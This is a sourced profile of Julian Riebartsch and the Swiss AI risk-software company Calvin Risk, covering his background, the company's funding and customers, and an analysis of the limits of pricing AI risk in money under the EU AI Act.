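# Julian Riebartsch: his career and the founding of Calvin Risk

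## Education and career before Calvin Risk

Julian Riebartsch is the chief executive of Calvin Risk, a Swiss company he co-founded in 2022 with Syang Zhou, its chief technology officer. Calvin Risk sells software that businesses use to list and test the AI systems they use, and to estimate how likely those systems are to fail and what a failure would cost. The company describes its customers as insurers and banks in its 2026 profile for an investor event, b2match's *Calvin Risk*. The software covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) as well as predictive and generative models, according to a job advertisement, b2venture's *Forward Deployed Engineer*.

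Riebartsch studied physics and then worked in venture capital before founding Calvin Risk. According to the fullest account of those years, a page in a startup directory, he took a master's degree in computational physics at ETH Zurich and also studied at the University of Tokyo. He then worked at Earlybird Venture Capital, followed by about four years as an early-stage investor at btov Partners, now called b2venture, which later invested in Calvin Risk. Two sources report that he worked at btov, but the other details of his studies and career come only from the directory page.

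### The available records

Calvin Risk and its investors have repeatedly identified Riebartsch as the head of the company. Their texts are promotional, but they are first-hand, and there is little reason to doubt them on this point. They contain almost nothing about his earlier life. His speaker profile for a March 2024 event, b2match's *Julian Riebartsch*, consists of his title and a description of the company's product and mission. Two funding announcements from the investor b2venture, *Calvin Risk closes a $1.5M Pre-Seed round* (2022) and *Calvin Risk secures $4M* (2024), quote him as chief executive but include no biography.

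Trade press adds less than one might hope. Tech.eu's *Swiss AI risk management startup Calvin Risk closes on $1.5 million* (2022) appeared in the same week as the first of those announcements, and its quotations from Riebartsch, Zhou and an adviser to the company match the investor's text almost word for word. The article therefore counts as a second printing of the company's message, with no reporting on where its chief executive came from. (It also spells his surname two ways, which matters to anyone searching for him.)

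The remaining sources are two sites that compile data. Zonebourse, a French-language financial site, lists Riebartsch's posts with starting dates in its register of company officers. Startup Intros, a directory of founders and investors, has a prose biography that is the only source for his degree, his time in Tokyo and his role at Earlybird. Neither site shows where its information came from. Both may have drawn on the same online profile, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be. A first-hand account of his education would settle most of the doubts, but none was found in his own words, on an ETH Zurich page or on an old btov team page.

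### Physics in Zurich and studies in Tokyo

According to Startup Intros, Riebartsch holds a Master of Science in computational physics from ETH Zurich. The entry does not list a year, thesis title or supervisor. "Computational physics" may be the name of the degree or his specialisation within a broader physics programme.

Computational physicists study systems whose equations are known but can't be solved with pen and paper. A standard teaching example is a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom on a grid points either up or down and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. Even a 20 by 20 grid has 2^400 possible arrangements, a number with more than 120 digits, so no computer can go through them all. A student instead writes a program that samples them. The program starts from some arrangement, picks an atom at random and calculates the change in energy, ΔE,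 from flipping it. If the flip doesn't raise the energy, the program makes it. Otherwise, it does so only with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. After many millions of steps, the average over the arrangements visited is a good estimate of how strongly the model would be magnetised at that temperature.

Much of the training is learning how far to trust a simulation's result. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Successive arrangements in the simulation resemble one another, so a million steps yield far fewer than a million independent samples. A student who counts every step as independent will report an error that is much too small. The program may also be wrong, and the usual check is to run it on a case with a known answer. A 4 by 4 grid of atoms,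 for example, has only 65,536 arrangements, so a computer can add them all up exactly.

At ETH Zurich, the field covers much more than the magnets described in textbooks. One of its professors lists simulations of quantum magnets, ultracold atomic gases and quantum computing in a profile published by the technology research firm Constellation Research, along with work on parallel computing and C++ software libraries. A graduate of such a programme can be expected to turn a loosely stated problem into a model, write fast code for it and estimate the error in the result. Nothing on record shows which of these subjects Riebartsch took, or whether he studied machine learning.

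Startup Intros mentions "studies at The University of Tokyo" but gives no subject, date or qualification, so it could mean anything from an exchange term to a longer stay. The University of Tokyo describes more than ten joint research projects with ETH Zurich, mainly in the natural sciences, and exchanges of researchers and students that involved, among others, its graduate school of information science and its centre for particle physics. It is not known whether Riebartsch went to Tokyo on such an exchange.

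### Earlybird and btov Partners

His first known investing role was at Earlybird, and Startup Intros is again the only source. The directory describes the role as early investment experience after his academic training but gives no title, date or length, so it may have been an internship or a full position. Earlybird says it backs European technology companies from the pre-seed round, usually the first money a company raises from outside investors, through the seed round to the larger Series A. Seed deals make up 60% of its business, and pre-seed and Series A deals make up 20% each. The firm now manages €2.5 billion and made 20 new investments in the past year, but Riebartsch must have worked there years earlier.

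Riebartsch's next employer is better documented. Zonebourse lists him as a private equity analyst at b-to-v Partners GmbH, a subsidiary in the btov group, from 1 September 2018, and as founder, chief executive and director of Calvin Risk from 1 September 2022. Those dates are exactly four years apart, which matches the length of time Startup Intros gives for his work at btov. Zonebourse gives no end date for the btov post and still lists it as current. The entry is probably out of date, since no other source has him working as an investor while running Calvin Risk.

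btov began in 2000. Zonebourse traces it to students at the University of St. Gallen who set up an online platform named BrainsToVentures with the backing of Swiss business angels, private individuals who invest their own money in startups. F4 Fund, a site with profiles of investment firms, confirms that btov became b2venture and describes a firm that still leans on its angels, inviting founders who have sold their companies to help fund the next ones. An undated event listing, Startupnight's *btov Partners*, gives it offices in Berlin, Munich, St. Gallen and Luxembourg and €420 million under management, with the translation company DeepL and the payments company SumUp among its best-known investments.

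Uke (2019) gives the same €420 million figure in the title of an interview with btov partner Alexander Stoeckel, *btov Partners is a European venture capital firm, managing about € 420m*. The interview dates from March 2019, half a year after Riebartsch's listed start, so the event listing probably describes the firm much as he knew it. Stoeckel ran the firm's Managed Partner Funds, which were portfolios of startups that btov tailored to individual clients. A btov investor could therefore be choosing companies for the firm's own funds, for one of these tailored portfolios, or for private investors who bought in directly. It is not known which of these Riebartsch worked for.

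An analyst is usually the most junior member of an investment team and spends much of the job screening companies. According to Startupnight, btov examined more than 3,000 investment opportunities a year, or about twelve every working day. Analysts typically find many of these companies themselves, at events and through founders who write in, and turn most of them down after a short look at the product, market and team.

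The analyst examines the few startups that remain more closely, talking to customers and rivals and checking the founders' figures. Startup Intros lists Riebartsch's fields at btov as digital technologies and "B2B SaaS", software that businesses rent by subscription. For a B2B SaaS company, the most useful figures are how many customers cancel each year and how much it costs to win a new one. The analyst also works out what the fund could earn. Suppose the fund pays €2 million for 20% of a company, and later rounds of investment cut that share to 12%. If a buyer then pays €100 million for the company, the fund receives €12 million, six times its investment. Most startups never come near such a sale, so the calculation has to allow for a good chance of losing everything. The analyst then writes a memo, and the partners decide whether to invest.

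The sources do not show how far Riebartsch rose above this level. The register lists only the analyst post, and the directory's "early-stage venture capital investor" could describe an analyst or someone more senior. No reliable source connects him with a particular investment at btov, or with any company that sold AI testing or risk software before he started Calvin Risk. The four years may have prepared him for Calvin Risk, but no statement by Riebartsch was found that explains why he left investing, or how his physics or his work at btov led him to the risks of AI.

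### Two biographies on one page

The Startup Intros entry needs more caution than a single anonymous source usually would, because the page contains two conflicting biographies under the name Julian Riebartsch. The second, which appears below the one used here, lists him as still a partner at btov, gives a different education and different earlier employers, and does not mention Calvin Risk.

The first account is more reliable. It lists him as head of Calvin Risk, which the company, its investors and the trade press all confirm, and its four years at btov fit the dates in the register. The second account is at best badly out of date, and its starting date at btov conflicts with the register. A promotion from analyst to partner could explain the difference in rank, but not the difference in education. The page's publisher may have merged two people's details or filled gaps with unchecked text.

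The first account is preferable, but some parts of it are better supported than others. The register supports the btov years but doesn't cover his degree or his time in Tokyo or at Earlybird. Zonebourse's page for Riebartsch lists several universities, including St. Gallen, the Technical University of Munich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but these were attended by people connected to him through the companies where he has worked. His ETH degree is plausible, and only a biography that is wrong about his present job contradicts it, but the claim comes from one unsigned page.

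### Research record

Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the general web found no paper or thesis under Riebartsch's name. Physicists have long posted their papers on arXiv routinely, so a published physics article from his student years would probably have appeared there. Master's theses, however, often stay in a university's own archive, and the searches did not cover ETH Zurich's repository, so it is unknown whether he wrote a thesis or what its subject was. A lack of papers would not be unusual for someone who left physics after a master's degree.

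Calvin Risk is an ETH spin-off, a label the university gives to companies whose business builds on its research, but this does not establish that Riebartsch, the chief executive, did any of that research. The company's b2match profile claims "deep expertise in financial services and secure AI research" and names both founders in the same sentence, without attributing either kind of expertise to a particular founder. Riebartsch's years at btov would fit the financial half of that description, although choosing startups to invest in differs greatly from running a bank or an insurer. No source found credits him with research on AI security.

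## Founding and leading Calvin Risk

Julian Riebartsch and Syang Zhou founded Calvin Risk in the summer of 2022 and were still running it in January 2026. By then the company had raised more than $5 million from investors, announced a public grant of $1.75 million and named two large British financial groups, Aviva and Lloyds Banking Group, among its partners. Several sources agree on the funding, but it is much less clear how many customers use the software in their daily work, because most information about them comes from Calvin Risk itself.

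### The founding and the ETH label

Calvin Risk was most likely founded in August 2022. The TOP 100 Swiss Startup Award's *Top 100 2025*, a ranking of young Swiss companies, lists that month for its incorporation and places its headquarters in Kloten, a town beside Zurich airport. The directory Startup.ch gives the same month, but it also has the same description of the company, so the two entries probably share a source. Zonebourse gives only the year, 2022. A Swiss company limited by shares comes into legal existence when the commercial register enters it, so an extract from the register would settle the date, but none turned up.

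Zhou leads the research project that the public grant supports. The company's funding and grant announcements give no degree or earlier employer for him.

ETH Zurich counted Calvin Risk among its 26 spin-offs of 2022 and described it as a kind of AI insurance. Unlike an insurer, Calvin Risk does not compensate customers when their AI systems fail. It sells software, under an annual licence according to the business directory SP Edge.

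In 2025 ETH added an "ETH Start-up" label alongside its label for research-based spin-offs, so it can now recognize young companies that aren't spin-offs. In January 2026, Calvin Risk still appeared as an ETH spin-off in its profile for b2match's *DeepTech Investor Summit*.

Calvin Risk is called a spin-off, but the ETH project or projects behind its product remain unidentified. The research could have been Zhou's own work, or a method that other ETH researchers developed and the founders took over. The company's announcements name no professor, research group, patent or paper. When the investor b2venture announced the first funding round, the outside expert it quoted was Tarek Besold, an adviser to Calvin Risk who worked at the testing company DEKRA Digital. It quoted nobody from ETH about the science.

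### Funding

Calvin Risk announced its first investment on 13 December 2022, about four months after its incorporation. The $1.5 million pre-seed round came from btov Partners (now b2venture) and Wingman Ventures. The company planned to use the money to expand its research and development team and validate its "risk quantification approach", a method for estimating what an AI failure might cost.

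btov was also Riebartsch's former employer, so its praise of the product is not independent. Andreas Goeldi, a partner at the firm, called the platform "the first universal product" to deal with companies' uncertainty about AI risks. His firm owned part of Calvin Risk and had known its chief executive as a colleague. The investment does suggest that people who had worked with Riebartsch were willing to back him, which counts for something, but it is weak evidence about the software. Wingman Ventures has no known earlier connection with him.

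In June 2023 a small group of business angels added a second instalment to the same round. Startupticker.ch's *Calvin Risk welcomes new investors in second pre-seed round* names one of them, Diana Zur Löwen, who was to contribute her expertise in marketing and social media. The article does not give the amount, and later figures are too imprecise to calculate it. The company has only described its total funding as "more than $5 million", and the first round and the later seed round already add up to $5.5 million.

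The seed round followed on 19 November 2024, with Join Capital and seed + speed Ventures leading a $4 million investment. Trade outlets covered it, including Tech.eu in *Calvin Risk raises $4M to enhance AI safety and compliance* (2024). Neither firm is among the investors named in 2022 and 2023, so their decision is a more independent sign of confidence than btov's, though it was still a bet on the company's future value. In the announcement, which the financial technology site FF News published in full, Calvin Risk said it would use the money to develop the platform and sell it more widely in Europe. It also reported growing revenue, without giving a figure.

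On 14 April 2025 Calvin Risk announced a $1.75 million grant from Innosuisse, the Swiss national innovation agency, for a project called "Validating AI Models & Quantifying Their Risk in Commercial Solutions". *The Swiss Innovation Agency Supports Calvin Risk's Project*, the company's text on FF News, names Zhou as the project's leader. The grant was the company's largest sum after the seed round, and was more than the $1.5 million that btov and Wingman Ventures had put in. Unlike an investment, a grant of this kind does not reduce the founders' stakes.

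The announcement does not name the funding programme. It was probably the one described in Innosuisse's *Start-up innovation projects*, because Startup.ch's news on Calvin Risk includes a September 2025 article about new projects under that heading. The company is not in Innosuisse's *Approved Start-up Innovation Projects*, but that list covers only 2023 and 2024, so it would not include an award from 2025. The grant therefore still lacks official confirmation.

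If that was the programme, three independent experts assessed Calvin Risk's application, and the agency's Innovation Council then decided whether the company could present its project in person. This would be the most thorough outside review in the company's history, although the experts assess a plan and not a finished product. Innosuisse pays at most 70% of a project's direct costs, so a grant of $1.75 million would mean a project costing at least $2.5 million, with at least $750,000 of it coming from Calvin Risk. Applicants must prove that they can afford their share, and the seed round five months earlier would have helped with that. The programme doesn't pay research partners, so the grant doesn't show whether an ETH group was behind the product.

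Innosuisse reserves this money for start-ups that do not yet offer a finished product on the market, although customers may already be running their prototypes. Calvin Risk would therefore have counted in 2025 as a company preparing to enter the market, only months after it had announced "customer adoption". Both can be true, since customers may have paid for pilots or the project may concern a new product. But the apparent conflict is a reason for caution about the partnerships the company has announced.

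### From pharmaceuticals to banks and insurers

Calvin Risk first targeted the insurance, pharmaceutical and technology industries. Riebartsch said at the time that the platform was most useful to organisations with fairly mature AI work, such as a company that already used some algorithms and wanted to standardise how it released new ones. By June 2023 the company had added banking. An undated profile on Startupticker.ch lists technology, insurance and banking but not pharmaceuticals, and the January 2026 profile on b2match is addressed only to insurers and banks.

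Insurance was the only financial business among Calvin Risk's first three targets, and the list got shorter over time. In its seed announcement, however, the company later described itself as "initially focused on financial services" and said that its platform had since proved useful in transport and telecommunications.

Neither founder explains the change in the sources found. One likely reason is that banks and insurers already employ people to check the mathematical models behind their prices and loans, so a supplier can sell them AI testing as an extension of that work. In 2023, Startupticker.ch described Calvin Risk's approach as closely related to traditional risk management and model validation. Most of the customers and partners the company has named are financial firms.

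### Customers

The first known customer was an international insurance group that Calvin Risk did not name. An undated press release on Startupticker.ch shares whole passages with the December 2022 funding announcement, so it probably dates from about then. The group was using hundreds of algorithms, some its own and some from outside suppliers. Calvin Risk was to adapt its platform for insurers and help the group decide which AI systems in development were ready for use. The two companies also hoped to create a product for the whole insurance industry.

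This was joint development, and the release is mostly about the future. It doesn't report the number of algorithms tested, any faults found or any money saved. In June 2023 Startupticker.ch reported that Calvin Risk had finished a first working version of its software and had worked with "an international insurance group", presumably the same one, to validate it further. The article described these projects as pilots. The available sources don't show whether the group later bought a licence.

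Aviva, one of Britain's largest insurers, came next. According to FF News' *Calvin Risk Announces Collaboration With Aviva*, dated 5 October 2023, Calvin Risk would work with Aviva's innovation team to learn how Calvin Risk's software could best help insurers, and the two companies would "explore introducing" common criteria for deciding when to adopt an AI model. Ben Luckett, Aviva's chief innovation officer, said he was excited to collaborate with a company that focused on measuring the risks of AI models. This is the only direct statement from a named customer in these sources, and he made it before the collaboration had produced results.

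Later descriptions of Aviva's involvement are stronger. In November 2024 Calvin Risk said that Aviva was working with it to ensure that AI systems used with customers were robust and fair. QA Financial's *Swiss AI startup raises millions to penetrate finserv space* went further, calling Aviva a new client that had begun to integrate the tools to test and monitor its internal software. The article also says that Aviva had signed up shortly before the seed round, more than a year after the collaboration was announced. Aviva may have moved from exploring the software to paying for it in the meantime. The journalist may instead have changed "partnership" to "client", since much of the article follows Calvin Risk's press release. No statement from Aviva about its use of the software turned up to settle the question.

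The same doubt applies to Lloyds Banking Group. Calvin Risk's seed announcement listed the bank as a partner, while QA Financial called it a major client that had hired Calvin Risk earlier in 2024. Neither describes what Lloyds used the software for. The announcement also names the Audit Research Center as a partner, for "third-line defence" products. In a bank, the third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both the business teams and the risk department.

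Calvin Risk is connected to Generali through the House of InsurTech Switzerland (HITS), an innovation hub that Generali Switzerland supports. By November 2024, Calvin Risk had joined the hub's "Innovation Garage". The company said this put it in "close proximity" to Generali's business units, which suggests access to possible customers but not a sale.

HITS is also the source of the only performance figure that may concern Calvin Risk's software. In March 2025 it entered a tool for automated AI testing in an insurance innovation competition and received a nomination. According to the public summary, Qorus' *Responsible AI* (2025), the tool cuts the effort of testing AI systems by 80%. The summary does not name Calvin Risk, though the tool's purpose and the timing fit. It also leaves out how testing worked before, how many systems HITS compared and who measured the reduction. Until HITS or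 Generali publishes these details, the figure is best treated as a claim in a competition entry, and it doesn't establish regular use at Generali.

Outside finance, Calvin Risk has reported working with Lufthansa Industry Solutions, the airline group's IT company. It says the collaboration led to the first generative AI model to earn an "Assessment Seal Certification" from TÜV Süd, a German certification company. Calvin Risk presented the seal as proof that it can guarantee AI models meet strict standards, but a certificate for one model can't prove that. It would show that an outside body had examined the model, but not how much Calvin Risk's tests had contributed to the result.

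### Awards and accelerator programmes

Calvin Risk's best-supported award is "Model Risk Management Product of the Year" in the 2024 technology awards from Risk.net, a trade publication for financial risk managers. The company says it won the award, and Risk.net's own list, *2024 Winners*, confirms it. Model risk is the danger of losing money because a mathematical model is wrong or someone uses it wrongly. The winners' lists for 2018 to 2023 don't include this category.

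According to Risk.net's *Markets Technology Awards 2024*, suppliers answered questions about their products within a word limit. A panel of eight from banks, other financial and technology firms, and Risk.net scored the shortlisted entries separately, then met to choose the winners. The competition drew more than 140 entries in 34 categories, or about four per category, but the number of Calvin Risk's rivals is unknown. The panel withheld awards where entries were too few or unconvincing, and only 26 categories had a winner.

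According to Risk.net's page for entrants, *Markets Technology Awards*, the judges decide "on the strength of entries alone", so they judged a written description of the software and did not test it. The deadline for entries was 1 September, evidently in 2023, when the company was about a year old and had just finished its first working version. The award shows that people who knew the field found the idea and its presentation convincing.

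Calvin Risk also says that the Swiss InsurTech Hub named it "InsurTech of the Year 2024" and that Hub France IA, a French AI association, ranked it first among AI risk management tools for banking. The only source for these honours so far is the company's own announcement.

Calvin Risk also won places in accelerator programmes, which connect young companies with mentors and large customers. According to copies of its posts on the data site Motherbase, it was selected for the 2025 FinTech Innovation Lab, whose London programme introduces start-ups to financial firms. In the same year it was one of ten Swiss companies on the Venture Leaders Fintech tour to London, and it entered the TOP 100, a ranking of companies no more than five years old chosen by a jury of early-stage investors. A press list on Parsers.vc also links it to two Swiss programmes from 2023, Kickstart and the Swisscom Startup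 Challenge, but the headlines do not name the participants. The two London programmes fit the company's turn towards banks and insurers, and its two best-known partners are British.

### The company in 2026

OnlineInfo.ch's *Tang John Kit*, a copy of public register data from 15 June 2026, shows that Calvin Risk AG was active in Kloten and that John Kit Tang, who lives in London, joined its board of directors in 2025. Martin Frick, of Herrliberg near Zurich, also joined in 2025, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Frick Dr. Martin*. Each can sign for the company only together with a second authorised person. The entries do not show whether either man represents an investor, though investors often ask for board seats after a funding round.

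The latest record of Riebartsch's position is from January 2026, when the company's b2match profile listed him as chief executive and Zhou as chief technology officer. A third representative was vice-president for strategic customer relationships, a sign that the founders no longer handled sales alone. The company said in the profile that it had "already deployed its platform with leading institutions" but did not name them. It was also small, and an undated post about a staff outing tags eleven people, including both founders.

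Calvin Risk has not published its revenue, profit or loss, or number of paying customers. Searches found no reports from the second half of 2026 that the company had raised a new funding round, been sold or changed its chief executive.

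## What Riebartsch says about AI risk

Riebartsch's public remarks on AI risk are few and short. Almost all come from announcements about Calvin Risk's funding and partnerships, so they also promote its software. Across them, he argues that a company should know which AI systems it has, test them before relying on them, and quantify the remaining risks.

### Public statements, 2022 to 2025

His earliest known statement, from the first funding announcement in December 2022, was more about customers than risk. He said that companies with "fairly mature" AI efforts gained most from the platform, and told b2venture that its benefit would grow as AI spread through large organisations. A company with two algorithms can track them in a spreadsheet, but one with hundreds may not know what it is running.

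By June 2023 Riebartsch had turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He told Startupticker.ch that assessing their risks was "still an open research field", a candid admission that his company did not yet have a settled method for the systems its customers were asking about. He said many companies wanted to use these models but feared "network hallucinations or data leakage", meaning fluent but false answers and the release of confidential information. By January 2026 Calvin Risk's profile on b2match listed hallucinations among more than 50 risk metrics, but did not explain how the software measures them.

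In October 2023, Riebartsch called the Aviva collaboration a step towards "safe, transparent, and trustworthy AI", according to FF News. He spoke in a 45-minute session called "Technology Deep Dive: FinTech" on 1 March 2024, according to his b2match profile, which does not summarise what he said.

Riebartsch made his clearest demand in November 2024, when Calvin Risk announced its seed round. He said in the release on FF News that corporate governance "must now include explicit AI risk management at the Board level". Large companies were moving in that direction. Fortune reported in October 2025 that 72% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, had named AI as a material risk in their annual filings that year. According to a headline on Risk.net's *Model risk* topic page, banks are still split over who should manage AI risk, with the teams that check mathematical models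 mostly in charge and some people arguing that AI is a risk to the whole enterprise. Riebartsch's position is closer to the second view, although a board can oversee AI risk and still leave the daily work to a model team.

QA Financial's article on the same occasion attributes more to him, including comments on "black boxes" and the penalties in the EU AI Act, but those sentences come from unattributed text in the press release. The release quotes him only in the remark about boards, a sentence on what the platform offers customers, and a closing line about helping companies "innovate confidently".

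The latest statement found from Riebartsch is from April 2025 and accompanied the Innosuisse grant. He said that rigorous testing was crucial as AI systems became more capable and autonomous, according to FF News. He added that Switzerland's neutrality and record of innovation made it "uniquely positioned" to lead in independent AI evaluation.

Two other articles may contain more of his views. b2venture refers readers to a Forbes piece from November 2024, "How Calvin Risk Wants To Help Companies Navigate AI Risk", and Startup.ch lists a profile of the company by the start-up organisation Venturelab from 29 September 2025. Searches didn't find the text of either. Startup.ch also lists a 2025 video about managing the risks of chatbots in insurance, but the listing doesn't name the speaker. It could have been a colleague, since others also speak for the company. World Summit AI's *Exploring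 the future of AI with Chris Preuss* (2023), for example, is an interview with Calvin Risk's principal data scientist. Searches found no statement by Riebartsch from 2026.

None of the statements found mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, where people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. His remark about growing autonomy comes closest, but it was about testing commercial software. Announcements aimed at banks and insurers are unlikely to discuss such dangers, so his silence there doesn't show what he thinks of them.

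### How the platform assesses risk

The method Riebartsch promotes begins with the AI inventory. At each stage of a system's life, from development to daily use, the customer's staff complete assessment tasks. The company calls these tasks "adaptive", presumably because they depend on the system or on earlier answers.

The tasks cover technical risks (performance, robustness and security), ethical risks (fairness, explainability and transparency) and regulatory risks (accountability, compliance and control). For a model that decides insurance claims, a technical test might check whether a slightly blurred scan changes the decision. An ethical test might compare how often the model rejects valid claims from men and from women. For regulatory risks, the insurer might have to name the person responsible for the model's decisions.

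The platform then calculates the probability of an adverse incident and its potential cost. Managers can see the results for each system and for the whole inventory, and follow how they change over time. Once a system is in use, the company can record incidents and their consequences, according to Startupticker's *Calvin Risk partners with large insurance group*, the company's press release of December 2022. Those records could later show whether the estimates were accurate.

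By late 2024 Calvin Risk was putting more emphasis on automated testing before a system goes into use, alongside software for applying a company's internal rules on AI. In its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the company says it also calculates the return on a customer's AI projects and the value-at-risk, and weighs costs against benefits. The OECD states that it does not vet the tools listed.

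Magloff reported in *Quantifying the risks of AI applications* (2023) that the company measures risk in money because technical reports on AI models often fail to show what a fault would mean for the business. Banks already measure loan risk in money, by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults by the amount owed at default and the share of that amount they expect to lose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a similar calculation for a single AI agent. It starts from US supervisory guidance of 2011, under which banks identify, measure, monitor and control the risk from their models because they cannot eliminate it. Calvin Risk's process has similar steps.

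None of the descriptions found includes a formula for the probability or cost of an incident, or an explanation of how the 50 metrics are used to calculate them. The searches did not cover the company's website, where it may have published formulas.

### A worked example

To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose an insurer's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a single incident that costs CHF 1 million, and otherwise causes no loss. The expected loss is 2% of CHF 1 million, or CHF 20,000 a year. The 99% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that covers the year's loss with a probability of at least 99%. The chance of no loss is only 98%, so the value-at-risk is the full CHF 1 million.

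If the chance of an incident is 0.5%, the expected loss falls to CHF 5,000. The chance of no loss is now 99.5%, so the value-at-risk drops to zero, even though the same incident can still happen. The drop happens all at once at a probability of 1%, so an analyst who estimates 1.1% will report a value-at-risk of CHF 1 million, while a colleague who estimates 0.9% will report zero.

Value-at-risk also ignores the size of any loss beyond its cut-off. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in an hour through a faulty algorithm. If a firm estimated a 0.5% annual chance of such a loss, its expected loss would be $2.2 million a year, but its 99% value-at-risk would be zero.

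Totals for a whole inventory depend on which systems fail together. Suppose three chatbots each have a 0.5% chance of a CHF 1 million incident and a value-at-risk of zero on their own. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one incident is about 1.5%, and their joint value-at-risk is CHF 1 million. If all three run on the same language model and one fault would hit them all, the chance of a loss stays at 0.5% and the joint value-at-risk is zero, but the loss would be CHF 3 million. The expected loss is CHF 15,000 in both cases. This is a practical problem because many companies build several products on one supplier's model. The public descriptions of the platform do not explain how it deals with shared faults.

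### Rare failures and little data

All these results depend on the probability of an incident, which is hard to know. Tests of the chatbot can measure how often it gives false answers, but not how often a false answer leads to an incident, because that depends on what customers do with it. Suppose the chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year and tests show that 0.3% of its answers are false, which makes 600 false answers. If one false answer in 30,000 leads to a CHF 1 million incident, the yearly chance of an incident is about 2%. If one in 120,000 does, the chance is about 0.5%, even though the test results are the same.

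Estimating the chance of an incident from experience takes a long time. If an insurer ran 100 such chatbots for a year and each had a 2% chance of an incident, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none. It would take about 300 incident-free years of chatbot use to conclude with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1%. Suppliers also update their models, and each update makes the old record less reliable as evidence about the new system.

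Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can estimate the chance of an accident because they can list the ways a component might fail, but that this can't be done for general-purpose AI. Their paper is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, whereas a bank's claims model is much narrower and its failures are easier to list. The difficulty therefore applies more strongly to chatbots and agents than to the predictive models that banks and insurers have used for years.

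Without data, people have to rely on judgment, and they may not be neutral. Murphy and Matthews point out that a team building an AI system has reasons to rate its risks as low, since a high rating can delay the launch or require expensive controls. They would ask questions that someone can check, such as whether the team has tested for bias and how often bias incidents have happened before, instead of asking directly how likely an incident is. Calvin Risk's assessment tasks may work in a similar way. Answers to checkable questions make a rating easier to audit, but choosing a probability of 2% rather than 0.5% based on them still takes a further assumption.

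The usual reply is that rough figures are still useful for comparing systems and deciding which to fix first. Insurers already work with such figures. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The alternatives are not obviously better. In *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, Enríquez (2025) criticises many firms' checklists and colour-coded charts as a "placebo".

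The reply holds when the differences between systems are large. If the chatbot's expected loss is between CHF 5,000 and CHF 20,000, a pricing model with an expected loss of CHF 500,000 clearly deserves attention first. But a board can't tell from that range whether the chatbot is riskier than a system rated at CHF 10,000. Rankings also remain correct if every team underestimates its risks to the same degree, but not if some teams are more optimistic than others. A board would therefore learn more from a range of losses and the assumptions behind it than from a single figure.

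### Harm to people's rights

Some harms have no obvious price. If a model wrongly refuses cover to people from one ethnic group, the insurer can estimate its own legal costs and lost business, but not the harm to those people. Enríquez accepts that this harm is hard to measure and suggests studying how regulators set penalties, since they already have to judge how serious it is.

That gives a company a workable number, but it measures only the company's own cost. Suppose a discriminatory model harms 1,000 people and would bring a fine of CHF 2 million if discovered. With a 10% chance of discovery, the company's expected loss is CHF 200,000. With a 1% chance, it is CHF 20,000, although the harm to those people is the same. A firm that ranked its systems only by expected loss could put this one near the bottom of its list. Calvin Risk assesses fairness separately and also reports risks qualitatively,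 which offers some protection if managers don't look only at the amounts in francs.

### The EU AI Act

Calvin Risk has used the EU AI Act as a selling point from the beginning. In its 2022 announcement, the company predicted that the law would increase demand for such products, and in the 2024 release it warned of strict requirements and "severe penalties for non-compliance". A KPMG partner explained to QA Financial that the strictest duties fall on high-risk systems, which must meet standards for risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness.

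The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. As passed, its rules for most high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, were to follow in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. None of the sources found confirms whether the delay became law, so it is unclear which dates now apply. A delay would give banks and insurers less reason to buy from Calvin Risk quickly.

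The Act also gives companies a motive to produce low figures. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a summary of research done with Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the way a company quantifies risk can affect how the law classifies its system, and so which rules apply. Providers and users of AI who calculate the risk themselves may engage in "risk hacking", choosing methods that put a system in a lower risk category than it deserves.

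### Independent evaluation

This danger is a good argument for the independent evaluations that Riebartsch called for in 2025. His company would profit from such evaluations, but he is not alone in supporting them. Jackson and colleagues, who wrote about catastrophic risks rather than Calvin Risk's market, also want independent evaluation to accompany numerical risk models.

It is less clear whether Calvin Risk itself provides such evaluations. Customers pay for the software and, according to the company's early descriptions, their own staff completed the assessments. An outside supplier can make the method more consistent, but a team that wants a low risk rating may still give favourable answers. The supplier also has a stake in the results, because a customer who dislikes them can decline to renew. An evaluator would be more independent if it chose the tests, could publish unwelcome results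 and did not depend on the tested company for repeat business.

Swiss neutrality may reassure a European bank that would rather not have an American or Chinese firm examine its systems, but it does not solve these problems because it has no bearing on whether an estimate is right. Riebartsch also made the remark while thanking a Swiss government agency for a grant, an occasion that invites praise of the country.

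Calvin Risk could support its figures by comparing them with the incidents its customers record. If it gave each of 500 systems a 2% chance of an incident within a year, about ten should have one. A count of two or thirty would suggest that the estimates were wrong or that the systems shared a fault. No published comparison was found.
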